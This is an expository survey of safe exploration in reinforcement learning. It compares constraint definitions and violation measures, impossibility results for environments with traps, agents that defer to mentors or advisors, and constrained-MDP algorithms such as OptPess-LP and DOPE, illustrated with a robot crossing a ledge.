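Expected damage has the same form as an ordinary value, which makes it convenient to work with. But limiting it still allows some very damaging episodes if the others do little damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example with two actions. "Left" brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and "right" ends the episode. If expected damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. One episode in six has no damage, but about 13% have more than 10 units. If the limit of 5 must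 hold with certainty, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies have an average reward of 5.

A chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\left(s_h \text{ is unsafe for some } h\right) \le \ell.$$

The probability of entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, because a robot that enters the pit once and stays for ten steps adds ten to the count. A limit on expected steps therefore limits the chance of entry, but it can rule out policies that the chance constraint would allow. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note that a constraint on a suitable cost can guarantee the chance constraint without being equivalent to it.

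A limit at every step can apply to the expected cost, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)] \le \ell_h$ for each $h$, or require $c(s_h,a_h) \le \ell_h$ with certainty. Limiting the expected cost of each step can still allow a large total cost. If the cost of a run is its probability $p$ of slipping, and $p$ is 5%, a limit of 5% per step lets the robot run all the time. On a ledge that takes 50 runs to cross, it would fall in 92% of crossings. Requiring certainty that the robot won't fall forbids every run unless $p$ is zero.

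Step limits can also be needlessly strict. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone that can safely use a lot of energy for a short time but must not drain its battery.

The workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel has two further alternatives. One is to stay within a set of states that an expert has approved, such as the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which a helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down. For the ledge robot, approving only the five cells forbids running if the rule must hold with certainty. The other alternative is to keep the expected reward above a minimum. This suits a chemical plant that has to cover its expenses while it tries out cheaper settings. If the minimum is the value of a known baseline policy, the requirement is

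$$V^{\pi}(s_1) \ge V^{\pi_{\text{base}}}(s_1).$$

With walking as the baseline, the robot is allowed to run all the way whenever $p$ is at most 0.1, no matter how often it falls. At $p=0.2$, it is not allowed to run even once per crossing. If the minimum were lowered to 0.6, it could run once per crossing, which has a value of 0.648, but not twice, which has a value of 0.576.

The table applies these requirements at $p=0.05$. In the expected-steps calculation, each crossing lasts ten steps and a fallen robot stays in the pit until the end.

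| Requirement | May it run once per crossing? | May it run all the way? |
|---|---|---|
| At least a 95% chance of getting home when recalled | No (85%) | No (69%) |
| At most 0.1 expected steps in the pit | No (0.5) | No (0.93) |
| At most a 5% chance of entering the pit | Yes (5%) | No (9.75%) |
| At most a 5% expected chance of slipping at each step | Yes | Yes |
| Never in the pit, with certainty | No | No |
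| At least the value of walking, 0.729 | Yes (0.770) | Yes (0.812) |

### Which policies have to comply

Many algorithms for constrained MDPs aim only for a final policy that meets the limit. *ACTSAFE* (As et al., 2024) reserves the term "safe exploration" for constraints that hold throughout learning, and notes that several well-known methods don't ensure this. A weaker requirement is that the policies used during training meet the limit on average, and a stricter one, which Kitamura and colleagues call episode-wise safety, is that each of them meets it.

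Even that can leave out some of the policies the learner runs. Suppose the owner allows a 1% chance of falling per crossing, and the robot runs from cell 1 with probability $\theta$ and otherwise walks all the way. At $p=0.05$, the robot complies if $\theta$ is at most 0.2. A learner at $\theta = 0.19$ might try 0.14 and 0.24 to find out which way to adjust $\theta$. At 0.24 the chance of falling is 1.2%, so the trial breaks the limit even if the learner never adopts that value.

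*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a definition under which every policy the algorithm runs to collect data must satisfy all constraints, including policies it runs only to estimate a gradient.

A limit on the probability of falling still allows falls, even if every policy complies with it. With a limit of 1% per crossing, the owner should expect up to 100 falls in 10,000 crossings. To keep the chance of any fall during those crossings below 5%, the owner could set the limit at 0.0005% per crossing. That allows about one run in all of training, while learning $p$ to within 0.05 takes 738 runs. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the strictest combination, which requires constraints to hold with certainty even during training. Under that requirement, a ban on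 falls would leave the robot on the ledge no way to learn $p$.

### Error cancellation

Averaging over training can hide violations. Let $C(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. The weaker measure of total violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(C(\pi_k)-\ell\right).$$

An episode below the limit subtracts from the total violation, so it can offset one above the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* with three investments that cost 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and a budget of 0.5 per round. An investor who alternates between the first two has a total violation of zero but goes 0.4 into debt every second round. Over 10,000 rounds, these debts add up to 2,000. Always choosing the third investment earns the same and never causes debt.

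The stricter measure counts only the excesses:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left\{C(\pi_k)-\ell,\,0\right\}.$$

For the alternating investor, this is 2,000. It is always at least as large as the weaker measure, and it is zero only if every policy stays within the limit.

Suppose the limit on the ledge is a 5% chance of falling per crossing, and the robot alternates between running all the way and walking all the way. In 10,000 crossings it falls 487.5 times on average, below the 500 the limit allows. Its total violation is $-12.5$ on the weaker measure and 237.5 on the stricter one. A robot that runs once in every crossing falls more often, 500 times on average, but has no violation on either measure.

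So the weaker measure limits the total number of falls but not how unevenly the risk is spread. If each crossing carries a different customer's parcel and every customer was promised a risk of at most 5%, the alternating robot exposes half of them to nearly twice that. Uneven risk also matters when large excesses do disproportionate damage, as a large debt might. Müller and colleagues point out that if a vehicle hits a wall, driving too cautiously in the next episode doesn't compensate for it. They also note that common algorithms swing between safe and unsafe policies in practice.

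Recent papers still treat the two measures separately. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) bounds the stricter measure when costs come from a fixed distribution, but only the weaker one when an adversary can change them between episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) modifies its algorithm to bound the stricter measure.

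Some episodes may be unsafe even with such a bound. If the stricter measure is at most $\sqrt{K}$, it can reach 100 over 10,000 crossings. With a 5% limit, the robot could run all the way in up to 2,105 of them.

### Specifying the harm

All these definitions assume that someone has described the harm correctly and that the learner can detect it. As and colleagues, for example, assume that the reward and cost functions are known and that the learner only has to learn how the environment responds to its actions. If an owner lists the pit as the only unsafe state, these definitions offer no protection against the robot knocking a lamp off the ledge.

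Requiring the robot to be able to return removes the need for a list of harms, but it covers only the changes that the model records. If the state is just the number of the robot's cell, the robot can break the lamp and still return to cell 1.

A natural objection is that describing the harm is harder than avoiding it once described, so the formal work starts after the hardest part is done. Amodei and colleagues' classification gives this some support. They place safe exploration among the problems where the designer has the right objective, and treat incomplete objectives separately. They also note that engineers can program a robot to avoid known dangers when there are only a few, but are unlikely to be able to anticipate every possible failure in a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

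Even a correct description may not be enough if people disregard the safeguards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents involving autonomous vehicles and concludes that the main cause of both was people's failure to engage with a safety feature, not the way the feature worked. In one of these cases, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

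The objection is weaker where the dangers are few and well understood. Pilots can state safe ranges for a helicopter, but an ordinary learning algorithm would still leave those ranges while exploring. The formal problem is therefore worth solving even if safety remains hard to specify in other settings.

Designers also don't always have to list the unsafe states themselves. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), the learner doesn't know in advance which actions are safe in which states. It starts from a set known to be safe and explores outward cautiously, although someone still has to define "safe". Wachi and colleagues also describe work on expressing constraints in formal logic or ordinary language, which makes it easier to use what people already know.

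Chen and colleagues go further by replacing observed costs with human judgments. People compare pairs of action sequences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single sequences are acceptable. The learner uses the comparisons to work out how to change its policy, and the yes-or-no judgments to estimate its safety margin. The yes-or-no judgments are noisy, and the probability of a "yes" rises with the margin, so small margins take many judgments to detect. In the most common model of such judgments, a margin of 0.1 produces 52.5% "yes" answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, distinguishing that from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 judgments. The judges also have to notice the harm. If they overlook a broken lamp, the learner can keep breaking lamps while satisfying every constraint.

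## Why safety during learning needs prior knowledge

Suppose the owner has described the harm perfectly, so the robot knows that the pit is the only danger and that nobody will rescue it if it falls in. The robot still doesn't know how likely a run is to end in the pit, and it can only find out by running. The argument that no learner can guarantee both safety and near-optimal behaviour without prior knowledge has three premises.

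1. Some action may lead to a trap, a state from which the learner can't recover.
2. Until the learner tries the action, it can't tell it from a harmless one.
3. To guarantee near-optimal behaviour, the learner has to try the action, because it may also be the best one.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show why safety during learning needs prior knowledge. In one, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action $b$ leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. A learner whose first action is $b$ with probability $q$ loses on average about $qT$ over $T$ steps in the first environment and $(1-q)T$ in the second. The larger of these losses is at least about $T/2$, so no algorithm can have regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in both environments.

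Careful testing doesn't help, because the tests themselves can make the robot fall. Suppose the owner will allow running only if the slip rate is below 1%. 299 runs without a slip certify this with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a frozen policy. But if the rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a fall during those runs is $1 - 0.99^{299}$, or 95%. The two percentages agree because the test can detect a slip rate of 1% only when the robot slips. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the owner's limit, the robot has a 26% chance of falling during certification.

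The data are also misleading, because a robot that nobody rescues sees only successful runs until the fall that ends the experiment. After twenty runs, a surviving robot has the same record whether the slip rate is 0.05, where it should keep running, or 0.2, where it should walk. If its behaviour must become optimal with probability 1 on every ledge, it can never give up running for good after a string of successes, because it could have survived those runs at a slip rate of 0.05. At 0.2 it therefore also keeps running after the same successes, and eventually falls with probability 1.

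### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a much more general version. Their agent assumes only that computable probabilities govern its environment. The environment never resets, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. Write $h_{<t}$ for everything that happened before step $t$, and scale discounted values so that 1 means the maximum reward forever. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

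$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

As with the robot already in the pit, an agent stuck in a trap still meets this standard.

The theorem's only assumption about the true environment $\mu$, called No Heaven, is that $\limsup_{t\to\infty} V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) < 1$ with probability 1. This means the agent's value eventually stays below some bound less than the maximum of 1. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable plan for $k$ steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The theorem states that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or is not accessible infinitely often.

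If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose the agent carries out some plan nine times in a recurring situation and then never again. Some computable environment behaves like the true one until the tenth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so its experience is the same in both. In the second environment a tenth attempt would be worth 1, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's value stays below 1, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore carry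 out every such plan infinitely often, including the one that destroys it with probability above $\varepsilon$. Its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows.

A sensible agent would ignore the far-fetched possibility of a paradise that opens on the tenth attempt. Similarly, one of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, and never tested it. The theorem still holds, and the example's implausibility is a reason to give up asymptotic optimality as a goal.

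### Ways out

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring before it finds the best action. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown date and a reward of 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that the date never comes. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed try at step 100, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward is at least 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stays with action 0. Such an agent's safety depends entirely on its initial beliefs. If it started out confident that a dangerous action was harmless, it could take that action.

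Another way out is to assume, as is usual, that there are no traps or that someone resets the learner. Cohen and colleagues object that an algorithm designed for a world without traps can fail catastrophically in a world that has them, whereas one designed for Gaussian noise often fails only slightly when the noise is different. People can sometimes make the assumption true, as parents do when they arrange a child's surroundings so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid states they couldn't leave unaided, such as when an object has fallen off a table, and to call for help if they got into one. The robots needed fewer interventions than with earlier methods, but they still needed someone who could undo the damage.

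A learner can also judge an action before trying it if similar states carry similar risks. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) combines this smoothness assumption with a set of states known to be safe, and proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner never visits an unsafe state. But smoothness doesn't help far from familiar inputs. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward of at most 1 that may be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing is positive at one familiar input and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every input over $T$ rounds lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one, committing might give a reward of 1 every time or a reward of $1-LT$. Always abstaining could forgo a total reward of $T$, and committing even once could lose about $LT$, so no algorithm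 can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

A learner with a known safe policy can fall back on it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) hands control to such a policy when the learner's own action might be unsafe, and bounds how often this happens. A good enough model of the environment serves the same purpose by letting the learner predict danger.

All of this knowledge has to be in a form an algorithm can use. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. The learner could instead ask for it when needed.

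### An advisor who stays out of traps

Kosoy's agent knows that its environment is one of $N$ candidate MDPs, each with finitely many states. At each step it either acts or delegates to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the attainable long-run reward, and in every state it takes a best action with probability above $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it may act at random. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory required the advisor's most likely action to be optimal.

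Each candidate also specifies how the advisor would behave in it. The agent chooses its policies by posterior sampling, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action in every candidate that is still plausible. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the slip rate on the ledge is either 0 or 0.05. Over a long enough horizon, any risk of permanent loss outweighs the benefit of a faster crossing, so a sane advisor never runs if the rate is 0.05. If the rate is 0, running is best, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the advisor runs from cell 1 more than 10% of the time. Once the robot sees the advisor run, it knows that running is safe. If the advisor walks 29 times in a row, the robot has good reason to think that running is dangerous, because the probability of this is below 5% when the slip rate is 0. One demonstration of running replaces hundreds of trial runs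 because the advisor already knows the slip rate and chooses accordingly.

The regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, out of a maximum total reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of delegations is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Both become negligible compared with the horizon as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But the regret bound grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$. With ten candidates, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound limits regret to 10% of the maximum total reward only for horizons above about $3 \times 10^{11}$ steps.

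A follow-up post, *catastrophe mitigation using drl*, relaxes the demands on the advisor by allowing it to lose some long-run value when a catastrophe is impending. The regret bound then depends on how quickly the best policy averts a catastrophe and on how often catastrophes threaten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2019), adds that under certain assumptions delegation also prevents tampering with the agent's reward or the advice it receives.

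### A pessimist with a mentor

In a complicated world, nobody can list ten candidate environments and be sure that the true one is among them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee that considers every computable environment. The more it expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control goes to zero.

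An approximation of Mentee ran in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, so Mentee can still misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself when it acts on its own.

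*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) made the agent cautious in its own actions too. The agent considers only enough of its most probable world-models to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best result in the worst of these worlds. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's result in that world would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero reward whatever it does.

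Their safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has not happened yet and is simple enough to compute. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world. The proof compares that world with a second one that is identical until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is the agent's initial belief in the second world divided by $w(\mu)$. No observation made before $E$ can distinguish the two worlds, so the agent's belief in the second never falls relative to its belief in the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the second world into account, and either avoids $E$ or leaves the decision to the mentor. This reverses the device used in the impossibility proof, since a hidden hell deters the agent from trying anything new, whereas the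 hidden paradise in that proof obliges it to try everything.

The designers don't have to know what $E$ is, which is a strength. But with $w(\mu) = 10^{-6}$ and $c_E = 10^{-3}$, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-11}$ of 1. The agent eventually matches the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no finite-time bound for either result. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple sets of world-models.

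*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains a rate with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects to gain little and risk much by trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to $-1$ or below. At step $t$, the agent also hands control to a mentor with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. Over the first $T$ steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor then grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$ for every small $\epsilon > 0$.

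The share of time the mentor spends in control shrinks slowly. At $\gamma = 0.99$, counting only the random periods, the mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million and about 4% around step $10^{12}$. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning about whole worlds by measuring how similar situations are. At each step the agent sees an input $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor with policy $\pi^m$. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe. The product of these probabilities over $T$ steps is the chance of getting through without one. The agent never observes $\mu$, but the mentor's action for a similar input $x'$ must be nearly as safe as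 its action for $x$:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This assumption is called local generalization, and it provably isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Suppose inputs fall at random between 0 and 1, and $L = 1$. Divide this interval into 1,000 sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and suppose that knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. An agent that guesses in every section faces an average risk of about 1 in 8,000 per step, and its chance of surviving a million steps is about $e^{-125}$. In general, if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, there are environments where a catastrophe is almost certain even though the mentor would never cause one.

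The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough that the agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already recommended that action for a nearby input, and otherwise asks the mentor. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, while requiring a nearby input limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and it asks about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ times. The excess risk is smaller in longer runs because the designer sets a stricter distance limit for them in advance.

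That paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets. Plaut and colleagues prove in the sequel that it can, even with infinitely many states. The agent's regret compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows the resulting workload for the mentor, ignoring constants.

| Numbers describing a state ($n$) | Share of steps with a request, $T = 10^6$ | Share of steps with a request, $T = 10^{12}$ | Run length at which the share falls to 10% |
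|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | $10^4$ |
| 3 | 18% | 3.2% | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | 87% | $10^{202}$ |

The last row corresponds to the robot with the 100-pixel camera. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space of states.

### What the helper has to get right

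The helper can make mistakes. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with its mentor, so their guarantee is worthless if the mentor is reckless. They reply that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should build it. That is reasonable but demanding. Even with $n = 1$, the sequel's bound allows about 32,000 requests in a million steps, and a mentor who gives a fatal answer once in 10,000 requests would give about three fatal answers over that many requests.

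The helper can also be too slow. These models assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act, but a car approaching a pedestrian may not have time to wait. Liaw and Plaut add that supervising every deployed system may be impractical, so they study abstention. Abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for the robot on cell 1 but not for a helicopter in the air.

A person who watches an agent and blocks its dangerous actions may fail to recognise a danger. Cohen and Hutter's design reduces this risk because the mentor never has to judge the agent's plans. A person might not see that a complicated sequence of actions is dangerous, but would never carry it out. However, the mentor still needs to know a safe action when it takes over, possibly in a state it would never have entered by itself. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer guarantees that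 the agent won't repeat it.

The hardest objection is that similar-looking states may differ. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, advice about one would be wrong for the other. They reply that a better description of the spots would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest state it has asked about. But measuring that distance correctly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they call a major open problem. The agent therefore still needs prior knowledge, in the form of a distance measure instead of a list of dangers. They also report that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class.

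In practice, agents can detect unfamiliar situations well enough to benefit from asking a mentor for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compared several rules for when to ask. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which they tend to learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved their performance, though the researchers said their methods still had "substantial weaknesses".

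## Keeping average harm within a limit throughout training

An owner who can accept a little harm on average may not need a mentor to be available. Algorithms for constrained MDPs can start from one policy known to be safe and use that tolerance to explore. Suppose the technician again returns the robot to cell 1 after every fall, the slip rate is 0.05, and the owner accepts a 5% chance of falling per crossing.

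### A linear program over visit frequencies

In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a cell doesn't depend on what the robot does elsewhere. A cost limit changes this, because a run from cell 3 may be acceptable only if the robot hasn't used up its allowance on cell 1. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) point out in *DOPE* that constrained MDPs have no Bellman equation and that sometimes only a randomized policy is optimal.

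One standard solution is to optimise visit frequencies instead of actions. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the learner is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so the problem becomes a linear program:

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \ell,$$

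$$\sum_{a} q_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q_h(s,a).$$

The equation in the second line requires the probability flowing into a state to equal the probability flowing out of it at the next step. A further condition fixes the starting state. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions gives the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

On the ledge, running once raises the value from 0.729 to 0.770 at a 5% risk. Running all the way raises it to 0.812 at a 9.75% risk, a slightly larger gain per unit of risk. The best policy therefore chooses at random on cell 1, running all the way in 51.3% of crossings and walking in the rest. Its risk is exactly 5%, and its value is 0.772.

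### Why the penalty method crosses the limit

The linear program needs a variable for every state, action and step. Many algorithms instead use a Lagrangian, or primal-dual, method, which charges the learner a penalty $\lambda$ per unit of cost and adjusts the penalty as it goes:

1. Find the policy $\pi_k$ with the highest $V_r^{\pi} - \lambda_k V_c^{\pi}$, where $V_r$ is expected reward and $V_c$ expected cost. This is an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda_k c$.
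2. Raise the penalty if the policy exceeded the limit, and lower it otherwise: $\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha(V_c^{\pi_k} - \ell)\}$.

The table follows the robot with $\alpha = 5$ and a penalty that starts at zero.

| Crossing | Penalty $\lambda$ | Best policy at that penalty | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Run all the way | 9.75% |
| 2 | 0.238 | Run all the way | 9.75% |
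| 3 | 0.475 | Run all the way | 9.75% |
| 4 | 0.713 | Run all the way | 9.75% |
| 5 | 0.950 | Walk | 0 |
| 6 | 0.700 | Run all the way | 9.75% |
| 7 | 0.938 | Walk | 0 |
| 8 | 0.688 | Run all the way | 9.75% |

These violations occur even though the calculation uses the true slip rate. The penalty rises only after a violation, and the robot keeps running until the penalty reaches 0.854, where running and walking are equally good. Smaller adjustments to the penalty make the first stretch of violations longer, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ it lasts 36 crossings. Starting with a high penalty only delays the violations, because the penalty falls while the robot walks. No fixed penalty helps either, because even at 0.854 the mixture of running and walking that meets the limit is only as good as always running or always walking.

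Over many crossings, the average risk does approach 5%. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, use essentially these updates on a model estimated from simulator samples, and output a random mixture of all the policies. The violations during training therefore happen only in the computer. A robot that learns on a real ledge commits them physically, and its safe crossings lower the average risk without undoing any harm from the unsafe ones.

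### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

When the slip rate is unknown, replacing the penalty with a linear program isn't enough to keep average harm within the limit throughout training. An optimistic learner assumes that a run it hasn't tried may be harmless, so it tries that run. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists five earlier algorithms, some based on linear programs and some on penalties, whose regret and constraint violation both grow like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes.

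Their own algorithm, OptPess-LP, shifts the two estimates in opposite directions. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward, as UCBVI does, but also adds one to the estimated cost:

$$\underline{c}(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + (1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits and $Z$ a logarithmic factor. The linear program then finds the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. Early on, even the safe starting policy looks too costly by this measure, so the learner simply runs that policy until the estimates improve.

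The robot can't learn about running by walking, but the 5% allowance lets it start running before it knows how often it slips. Even if every run ended in the pit, a robot that ran once in 5% of crossings and otherwise walked would fall in only 5% of them. Suppose it has made 100 runs this way and slipped five times. By Hoeffding's inequality, the slip rate is below 17.2% with 95% confidence, so the robot can start 29% of its crossings with a run. After 738 runs with the same share of slips, it can start 53% with a run. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the owner has agreed to some falls and the technician makes them reversible.

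With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP never runs a policy that exceeds the limit. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{H^3}{\ell - c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

plus terms that hardly grow with $K$, where $c_0$ is the expected cost of the safe starting policy. The learner has to know that policy, and in the basic version also $c_0$.

The real bonuses are far wider than those in the 100-run example. With six states, four steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and a billion planned crossings, the robot walks for about the first 510 million of them. Bura and colleagues found the same weakness when they implemented the algorithm, which kept choosing the starting policy for long stretches.

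Their alternative, DOPE, has tighter bonuses and is also optimistic about the transitions, choosing the most favourable probabilities that the data allow along with the policy. This lowers the regret by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, to order $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/(\ell-c_0)$, still without violations. On the ledge, walking would pass DOPE's cost test after about 800,000 crossings. The proof uses a longer initial period, of order $S^2AH^4/(\ell-c_0)^2$, which is 7.4 million crossings if constants and logarithmic factors are ignored.

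One simulation concerned video streaming. A device holds up to 20 packets, and a base station can send more by a fast service, which delivers with probability 0.9, or a slow one, with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service in at most half of the ten steps on average. DOPE never broke the limit in 20 runs, and its regret began to level off while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. An optimistic algorithm without pessimism had lower regret than either but broke the limit substantially.

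### Weaker prior knowledge, several objectives

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach in October 2026 to learners with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, that the owner weighs against each other. They use the safe starting policy throughout training. In each episode, the algorithm computes a candidate policy and an upper bound $u$ on its cost. If $u$ exceeds the limit, the algorithm runs the safe policy instead with probability

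$$\psi = \frac{u-\ell}{u-c_0},$$

which brings the expected cost of the combination down to at most $\ell$. If a candidate's risk of falling might be as high as 20%, for instance, the robot walks in 75% of crossings. The risk is at most 5% before the coin toss, but it may be 20% once the toss has favoured the candidate.

Li and colleagues also cover the case where a safe policy is known to exist but is not given in advance. Their algorithm first runs an estimation phase to find one, and may violate the limit while doing so. Afterward, with high probability, every policy it runs is safe. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, also bounds the total violation without a known safe policy, but safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in that total, whereas Li and colleagues' bound counts only the amounts over the limit.

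| Algorithm | What the learner knows beforehand | Loss per episode after $K$ episodes | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^3A/K}\,/\,\Delta$ | None |
| DOPE | A safe policy and its cost | $H^3S\sqrt{A/K}\,/\,\Delta$ | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy | $H^3\sqrt{S^3A/K}\,/\,\Delta$ | Bounded after offsetting |
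| Li and colleagues, main version | A safe policy and its cost | $H^5\sqrt{S^3A/K}\,/\,\Delta^2$ | None |
| Li and colleagues, weakest assumptions | That a safe policy exists | $H^5\sqrt{S^3A/K}\,/\,\Delta^2$ | Bounded at first, then none |

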